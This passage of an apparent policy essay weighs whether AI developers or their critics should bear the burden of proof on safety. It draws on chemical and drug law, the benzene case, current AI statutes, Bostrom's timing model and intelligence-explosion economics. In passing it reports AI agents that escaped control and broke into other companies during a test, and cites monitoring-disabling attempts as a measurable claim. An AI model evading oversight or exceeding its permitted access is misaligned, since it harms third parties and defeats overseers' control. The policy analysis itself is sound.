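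Drugs are easier to regulate than AI in some ways. A company can try a drug on a few hundred volunteers, and a bad drug rarely harms people who don't take it. A trial of a frontier model might miss the rare misuse that matters most, and the victims could be people who never used the model.

### Chemicals

The United States began with the opposite rule for chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that one posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard without the tests. In four decades it ordered tests on about 200 existing chemicals and restricted five. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a court overturned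 most of the ban in 1991 because the agency hadn't shown that it was the least burdensome way to control the risk.

Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but could go ahead if the agency didn't object. Only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. The companies had little to gain from a worrying test result, and AI developers are in the same position when training continues by default.

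In 2016 Congress changed the default for new chemicals. A company now has to wait for the EPA's decision, and the agency must restrict any chemical it has too little information to judge. The EPA can also order tests more easily. For chemicals already in use, it must still show an unreasonable risk, though it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It banned the last imported form of asbestos in 2024. But it has missed the 90-day deadline for most new chemicals, which suggests that it needed more staff as well as more power.

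The European Union went further in 2006 with a regulation called REACH, whose best-known article is titled "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year, whether old or new, must register it with safety data, and the data requirements rise with the quantity. But the European Chemicals Agency checks only some of the files in detail, so registration isn't approval. Most of the files the agency examined in 2018 lacked important safety information, although it had picked many of them because they looked doubtful.

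REACH uses a stricter rule for the substances of most concern, including some that cause cancer. Once the EU puts one on its authorisation list, a company needs permission to keep using it. The company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Companies therefore bear a burden of production for ordinary chemicals and a burden of persuasion for the worst ones. The same arrangement would be reasonable for AI models.

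### Does the rule amount to a ban?

The main objection to Akash's post was that its proposal amounted to a ban. One commenter argued that making companies show safety works when people already know that some designs are safe. Nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like for advanced AI, the commenter said, so a regulator who enforced the rule literally would stop all development. If the regulator accepted something less, only large companies might be able to afford the paperwork, or companies might prove something irrelevant, such as that a chatbot will never use a racial slur. Miotti concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

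Some people in the thread thought "proof" was the wrong word. One suggested a "burden of evidence", which a company might meet by reporting how hard it had tried to break its own model and that it had found no problems. This avoids a ban, but it is close to the practice Akash had criticised. The difference is that the company now pays for the search, which is worthwhile only if a regulator also decides how thorough the search must be.

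Others pointed out that training a model not to deceive people may be easier than catching a finished model that does. A regulator who accepted only tests of behaviour could therefore make safety harder to show than necessary, so regulators should also consider evidence about training.

Another reply is to raise the requirements gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs. As systems become more capable, companies would have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval in advance. This would give researchers time to develop better methods. If they don't succeed, the objection will apply again when approval becomes compulsory.

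Some supporters accept that the rule would ban certain systems. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares an AI model with a metal bar, which engineers can test against a known load at a known temperature. No such standard exists for AI models, so nobody is entitled to treat them as "assumed safe". This position is consistent, but its supporters should openly defend the ban and the loss of whatever good those systems would have done, because presenting the ban as ordinary product safety is misleading.

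The strength of the objection depends on the standard of proof. A good test can be enough to meet a 5% risk threshold, even for a decision-maker who initially puts the risk at 20%, but no existing method could show that the risk from a very powerful model is below 1 in 100,000. The objection is therefore strong against requiring affirmative safety with extremely low thresholds, but much weaker against placing the burden on developers in general.

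### Claims that nobody can check

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident, thinks that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for an outsider to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An auditor could check a claim that a model tried to disable its monitoring twice in 10,000 coding sessions, but not a claim that it is "well aligned". Vague and incomplete claims are a problem even before anyone chooses a standard for judging safety.

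Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from AI could help set standards. Publication would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they examine. She wants these investigations to be more like ordinary science, in which people think of ways a model might be dangerous and then look for evidence, and less like checking a safety case.

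If Cotra is right, a burden of production is more urgent than a burden of persuasion. A supporter of affirmative safety could reply that companies will make precise claims once they can't sell anything without them. Drug law gives this some support, since Congress required evidence of efficacy in 1962 and the FDA didn't define an adequate trial in detail until 1970. But medical researchers already knew how to run a controlled trial, while nobody has an equally good method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. For that risk, Cotra seems right to put production first. The case for demanding persuasion sooner is stronger for narrower dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a known pathogen.

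### What the law requires

The main American and European laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure and assessment. The table lists the main duties they place on the largest developers. The dates and deadlines for New York come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, and the audit requirement comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

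| Law | Main duties | If nobody has shown that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Release allowed |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Release allowed |
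| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Release allowed |
| EU AI Act, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Release allowed, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model |

California's SB 53 forbids developers to lie about a model's danger but doesn't require them to persuade anyone that the danger is small. Suppose a developer reports truthfully that its new model might help someone make a weapon and that it isn't sure its safeguards will work. It has met its duty to disclose. Releasing the model would break SB 53 only if the company's own framework ruled it out, and the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

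Developers must also send some information privately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice all require periodic reports, but that companies have little guidance on what to say about models they use internally. It recommends that the reports cover what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

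The Illinois audits could make such information more reliable, depending on who chooses the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance would be better because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money.

The EU's AI Act puts a burden of persuasion on developers for one question, whether a general-purpose model presents systemic risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the Act presumes this risk if the model's training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject arguments it finds poorly supported. But a developer that loses this argument only gets extra duties and can still release the model. The Jerusalem Post's headline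 *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* therefore makes the law sound stricter than it is.

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to a safety case. Companies that sign it promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report justifying that judgement. The developer still decides first, and the Commission would have to intervene to reverse that decision.

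Several proposals would go further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wants national rules that include independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in regulation that include safety evidence before release and a power to stop.

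Anthropic has drafted a US bill that would allow the government to block the release of some AI models. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that it would cover models that risk killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release, and that the risk would have to be imminent. The full text isn't public, but the party asking a court to act normally has the burden of persuasion. Under that rule, the government would have to persuade the judge, and an undecided judge would have to allow the release.

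### Prohibition until two conditions are met

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults thought that nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

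Under affirmative safety, a single company can apply with evidence about its own system, and a regulator decides. The statement names no regulator and leaves open how to measure a consensus. A large minority of unconvinced scientists would keep the ban in place. Researchers would have to convince them by studying weaker systems, since nobody could build the banned ones to test them.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others criticised the statement for not explaining how a ban would work, and pointed out that one would be hard to implement. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of shared goals can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of signing the statement, but a government couldn't enforce the ban without deciding which training runs count as developing superintelligence.

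The condition about public support deals with the lack of consent more directly than any safety case could. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligent system would be safe, people might not want one, perhaps because they would lose their jobs or don't want machines to run their country. A developer couldn't overcome those objections with more evidence of safety.

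## The case for making those who would slow AI show danger first

Suppose a woman wants to keep bees in her garden and her neighbour is afraid of them. Few people would make her prove that the bees will never sting anybody. She could keep them unless the neighbour pointed to some unusual danger, such as a child next door with a severe allergy.

People who oppose a slowdown want AI developers to have the same freedom. A developer could train and release models unless somebody persuaded a regulator or court that this would be dangerous, and development would continue if the regulator or court were unsure. Some arguments for this rule are about rights and others are about consequences, and not all of them are compatible.

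### Coercion needs a justification

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a "presumption in favor of liberty", under which lawmakers should, other things being equal, leave people free rather than impose a duty on them. The burden of giving a reason therefore falls on people who want to ban an activity, not on those who want to continue it.

This gives the agnostic, who said "we do not know, so carry on", the justification he needed for carrying on. He can now say that a ban threatens people with fines or prison for work that may be harmless, and that a government shouldn't do this on a guess.

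But Feinberg spent most of the book on the reasons that overcome the presumption. The main one is harm to others, in which he included the risk of harm. He argued that the graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the law may step in, and the more useful the activity, the more risk it is reasonable to accept. This is close to the threshold formula. Whoever wants a restriction still has the burden of proof, but if the possible harm is the death of millions, a fairly small probability can meet that burden.

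Hardly anybody thinks the presumption of liberty protects drunk drivers, even though most of them get home without hitting anyone. A developer can fairly answer that we have records of the crashes drunk drivers cause but no comparable records for frontier models. But that is a point about the evidence, and it doesn't give the developer a right to expose other people to a serious risk. The presumption is much stronger for a student who runs a small model on her laptop, because she is unlikely to harm anyone else.

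### What a regulator had to show about benzene

The U.S. Supreme Court put this kind of burden on a safety agency in 1980. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The U.S. limit for benzene in workplace air had been 10 parts per million since 1971, and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut it to 1.

OSHA's general policy for substances that cause cancer was to presume that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. So when OSHA proposed the new benzene rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, not on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

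The court rejected the new limit by five votes to four, although the five didn't agree on why. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk", because a safe workplace doesn't have to be free of all risk. He said OSHA had avoided this duty by making industry prove that a safe level existed. In a passage that only two other justices joined, he added that OSHA had to show a significant risk was at least more likely than not.

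Stevens explained "significant" with two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will give somebody a fatal cancer, the risk clearly isn't significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk. He left OSHA to draw a line somewhere in the millionfold gap between them.

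"More likely than not" applies here to the existence of the risk. OSHA could act if it showed that a worker's risk of death was probably at least one in a thousand. It didn't have to show that any particular worker would probably die. Under a similar rule for AI, critics would only have to prove that there is probably a real chance of a catastrophe.

Stevens's water example overlooks how small risks add up across many people. If each of the roughly 225 million Americans alive in 1980 had drunk one glass a day at that risk per glass, about 80 of them would have died each year. A tiny risk per conversation could add up in the same way for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so lawmakers who copied Stevens would need to specify whether they meant the risk per use, per person or per year.

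Stevens denied that regulators would now have to wait for deaths. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, and lower the limit if the results were bad. He was also interpreting only one law, and he noted that Congress had put the burden on industry in some other laws about toxic substances. Congress could do the same for AI.

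Stevens's critics thought the ruling would kill people. *The Benzene Case*, a law review note, opens with a remark he made at the hearing: "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA had to produce numerical estimates, and it didn't adopt the 1 part per million limit again until 1987. By then it estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's one in a thousand. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

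Critics also blame the ruling for slowing OSHA's later work, though other factors slowed it too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that since 1981 OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. At that pace, an AI agency that began a rule when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 would finish it around 2026.

### Allowed first, regulated later

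In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy scholar Adam Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they arise. If governments plan around hypothetical worst cases, he argues, the best cases will never happen. His example is the commercial internet, which American companies built in the 1990s largely without prior approval.

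In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant argued that companies had been free to sell almost every technology without first showing it was safe. They sold DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos for years, and governments restricted these products after people saw the damage. Even drug companies didn't have to show safety until 1938. He also didn't want developers to have to wait for public approval. In nearly all of the 20 countries covered by one survey, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe, although scientists had studied it for decades and largely agreed that it was safe. He concluded that anyone who wants to treat AI differently from other technologies should show that it is different.

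*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* adds that societies usually regulate technologies too much, and that Barnett has trouble naming one they clearly regulate too little. If he is right, people who push for AI rules will probably get more regulation than they should want.

But the historical examples are a problem for this argument. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the United States didn't finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. Allowing a technology first works best when people notice the harm quickly, can tell what caused it, and can repair it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make part of this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, although they oppose most restrictions on AI development. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to its maker, but researchers still disagree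 about what social media does to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble vehicles in this respect and others to resemble social media. They concede that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very rapidly, but they had seen no sign of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

Another participant in the pause debate compared the demand to show a difference with asking somebody to prove that transporting dragons differs from transporting cattle. Dragons can fly and breathe fire, he argued, so nobody should start by assuming they are the same. His opponent had a good answer. He said these facts meet the burden of proof rather than shift it to the other side, and that he had not yet seen equally concrete facts about AI. *The Technology Bucket Error* prompted a similar exchange. One reader agreed that nobody can work out what AI will do by starting from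 "technology is good" or "technology is bad", but thought that many people are biased against anything new.

The pause debate also produced a compromise that splits the burden. Critics would first show danger in principle, and each developer would then show that its system was safe in practice. The proposer gave the example of nuclear weapons. At first, anyone who objected to digging up ore would have had to explain why, but once physicists understood chain reactions, people should have been able to ask bomb makers to show that an accident was unlikely, even before Hiroshima.

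The defender of permissionless innovation thought this made sense, but as a reason to require approval for specific models, not to impose a general pause, which seemed to require developers to prove that AI in the abstract could be safe. Someone else replied that the two policies could be nearly the same. A moratorium that lasts "until it is safe to proceed" and an agency that forbids unapproved models both stop development by default and let a developer go ahead once it has provided enough evidence of safety.

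The compromise is attractive, but it depends on how much evidence is enough to show danger in principle. If any plausible story is enough, critics met their burden years ago, and the rule is no different from requiring developers to show safety first. If only an actual catastrophe is enough, developers won't have to show anything until it is too late. It seems more sensible to ask for evidence about a type of system. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, a regulator could reasonably require developers of similar agents to show that theirs are contained, but the escape doesn't justify requiring the same from developers of a program that reads X-rays.

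### Estimates that nobody can defend

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that critics can justify burdensome restrictions with the probability estimates they have. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask how they knew. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give a good answer to the same question about human extinction from AI. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government must be able to explain the basis for any probability it relies on.

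A car insurer can justify its risk estimates with thousands of past accidents, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have records of small impacts and a reliable theory of the physics. Nobody has a similarly reliable theory for predicting how AI will develop or whether people will keep control of it.

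Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among people with strong records in forecasting was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

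A forecaster could exaggerate the risk of rare disasters for a whole career and still have an excellent record, so we can't use track records to decide whose estimates of those risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by their scores, we would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

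They conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". In their view, people who want restrictions must defend the high risk estimates they rely on, while low estimates need less scrutiny because nobody is using them to limit anyone's freedom.

This last step is the weakest. A government that lets a company expose the public to a risk is relying on a low estimate of that risk, even if it never states one. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. A reader commented that this prediction is no easier to support than the ones they reject.

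Forecasters also don't have to agree on a probability for it to be useful. Even at a 0.38% risk of extinction, a restriction that eliminated the risk would be worth having if extinction were more than about 260 times as bad as the losses from the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because a large enough loss can make any probability seem urgent. That is a problem at one in a billion, but 0.38% is nearly four in a thousand, and Stevens thought one in a thousand could be enough for a rule about petrol vapour. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of such probabilities in policy. Hickman discloses that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

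In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that further research could show the risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they expect organisations to give an AI system more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. If a company told a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of something important.

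OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, so a system can do damage before anyone has decided to trust it. The damage was limited, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the company found a fault and can now correct it. Oddly, calling a risk speculative in their sense also gives a reason to wait. If research can settle whether the danger is real, waiting for the research has some value, as it did for Arrow and Fisher's valley. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 rather than assuming it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that pointing a telescope at an asteroid costs far less than holding back an industry. They want governments to prepare for surprises instead, for example by strengthening computer security.

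Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a surge of interest in their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange because a single product shouldn't change anyone's mind about where AI is heading. The same reasoning may apply to people who changed their minds in the other direction after July 2026.

### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the dangers of AI widely known, puts these deaths at the centre of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

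In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. One more year of AI gains them 10% of their consumption, and the expected loss is 1% of six times their consumption, or 6%, so they should keep it running. As they get richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume.

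How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should run it for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start in either case.

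Bostrom notes that a society in Jones's model will accept much more risk if AI also makes people live longer. His own model is about exactly this. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Their remaining life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now beats never launching it when:

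(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only extended the average from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33%.

Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom also works out how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p be the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The best waiting time is:

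t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table shows the formula's results for several values.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
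| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting usually isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom then accounts for factors such as people's dislike of gambling with their lives and a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In many versions of the analysis, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

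Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent. His reaction is understandable, given the 97% figure. But in the version with safety tests, Bostrom wants developers to launch early if the results are good and keep waiting if they are bad. The paper therefore gives little support to a rule that lets developers deploy a superintelligence unless critics prove it dangerous.

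Bostrom's most important assumption is his choice to consider only people who are already alive. Readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that this choice determines the answer before the modelling begins. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about people alive today, but that governments come closer to caring only about their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live.

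If we do count future generations, a delay of a few years matters far less than whether humanity survives. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose those other threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should then wait about 29 years before deploying superintelligence. Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same starting risk and rate of decline.

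People alive today might also reject the gamble for their own reasons. Jan Kulveit, one of the LessWrong critics, pointed out that they want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. A few companies would also be making the choice for eight billion people, whereas a heart patient chooses her own operation. Other critics complained that the model ignores outcomes worse than death, or that medical research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a reason to wait longer.

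The victims of delay are still real, and anyone who wants a restriction should count them. But anyone who cites them as a reason to oppose a restriction should show that the restricted system would have saved them. A limit on the largest training runs, for example, might not affect most medical AI.

### Rivals who keep going

A restriction may achieve little if somebody else builds the same system. Trump made this kind of objection to a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed the American companies' calls for one as "fearmongering". In a TechRadar feature, *Pacing the Frontier*, the security executive John Strand compares the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the rivals did eventually start to discuss limits.

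This argument defeats a restriction only if the rival is willing to continue alone, is close enough to take the lead during the delay, and would do more harm by leading than the restriction prevents. There must also be no workable agreement that would slow both sides. These are factual claims about a foreign government, and people who make them need evidence as much as anyone else.

Racing also makes an accident more likely, because a developer afraid of losing has less time for safety. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. In their model, adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger, and so can letting teams know how far ahead or behind they are.

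Suppose careful development has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and hurried development has a 15% chance, whoever does it. Suppose also that victory for the rival would be as bad as an additional 10% chance of catastrophe, and that the rival has a 10% chance of winning even if the leader races. Racing is then as bad as a 16% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down is as bad as a 5% chance if the leader still wins and a 25% chance if the rival wins, so slowing down is better unless it gives the rival more than a 55% chance of winning. If victory for the rival were as bad as a 50% chance of catastrophe, that threshold would fall to 25%. The argument from rivals is therefore strongest for people who think losing would be nearly as bad as an AI catastrophe and that even a short delay would probably mean losing.

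The leading AI developer can also slow down without any agreement by using up part of its lead. Bostrom finds this pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading developers are only months apart, so the pause would be short. He is more worried about government bans, which could push the work into military projects or countries that cooperate less.

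The argument from rivals is hard to combine with the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race by neglecting safety, because accidents mostly hurt the country that has them. They point out that there was an arms race for nuclear weapons but none for nuclear power. If they are right, a rival that gets a new model a year earlier has gained an ordinary commercial advantage, and a country can tolerate a year's delay. If a year's lead could instead decide which country dominates the world, AI is so powerful that critics have nearly shown it to be dangerous in principle.

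*AI Is Not Normal Technology* takes the second view openly. It rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with earlier technologies, but still opposes slowing Western defences while adversaries improve their means of attack. This position is at least consistent, but anyone who holds it can no longer ask critics to show that AI is dangerous, and has to argue that keeping up the pace is the safer way to deal with the danger.

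## What the models of AI-driven acceleration say, and where they conflict

How fast AI improves once AI systems do most of the research partly determines how much a delay would matter and how long critics would have to find evidence of danger. Economists and AI researchers have built some models in which progress keeps speeding up and others in which it slows down again.

### The feedback loop

A company can get more from the same chips by improving its software, which here includes training methods. Software efficiency doubles when the same performance takes half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

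Researchers describe the returns to software research with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But improvements usually get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for that.

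Suppose a company has just handed its research to AI, r is 1.2, and the first doubling takes a year. To double efficiency, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much new work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. In general:

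time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth | 8.5 months | 12 months | 20.2 months |
| Fifth | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24.0 months |
| Total | 4 years | 5 years | 7.3 years |

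If r stayed at 1.2 forever, efficiency would double faster and faster until it became infinite after about nine years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall eventually, but AI could improve enormously before it did. If r stayed at 0.8, progress would never stop, but it would keep getting slower.

Nobody has measured r well. Forethought, a research organisation, has done much of the work on it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It estimated that full automation would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and gave about a 20% chance of more than ten.

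A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses from five lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to estimate r from data on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges included values above and below 1, and they thought the underlying data were poor.

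Cunningham and colleagues updated the calculation in September 2026. They assume software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which puts r at 1, on the border. They also drop the assumption that AI already does all the research and ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves a little.

Cunningham and colleagues measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress can keep accelerating by itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong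 enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. With that growth rate, if research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1, the necessary gain would fall to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very probably too high. If the true figure were twofold, the actual gain would be about 4% per point, and the feedback would again be too weak.

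### The compute bottleneck

AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, often by training other models. If the chips for those experiments are already in use, a company that adds a million of these systems may get more ideas but be unable to test them.

Whether labour can replace scarce computing power depends on the *elasticity of substitution*. This is the percentage change in a company's ratio of computing power to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per worker, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and at zero the company needs them in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines.

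Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally at first, and then AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the computing power for experiments stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, effective research effort grows about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. With an elasticity of zero, the extra labour doesn't increase it at all.

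Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. In their baseline model, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that AI labour could replace much of the missing computing power.

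They then changed one assumption, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because useful experiments may need to grow with the leading models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, AI labour is almost useless without more experiments.

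The difference matters because with an elasticity below 1, software alone can produce runaway growth only if, as software gets better, improvements get so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans could produce the same growth. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. With an elasticity above 1, runaway growth looks at least possible.

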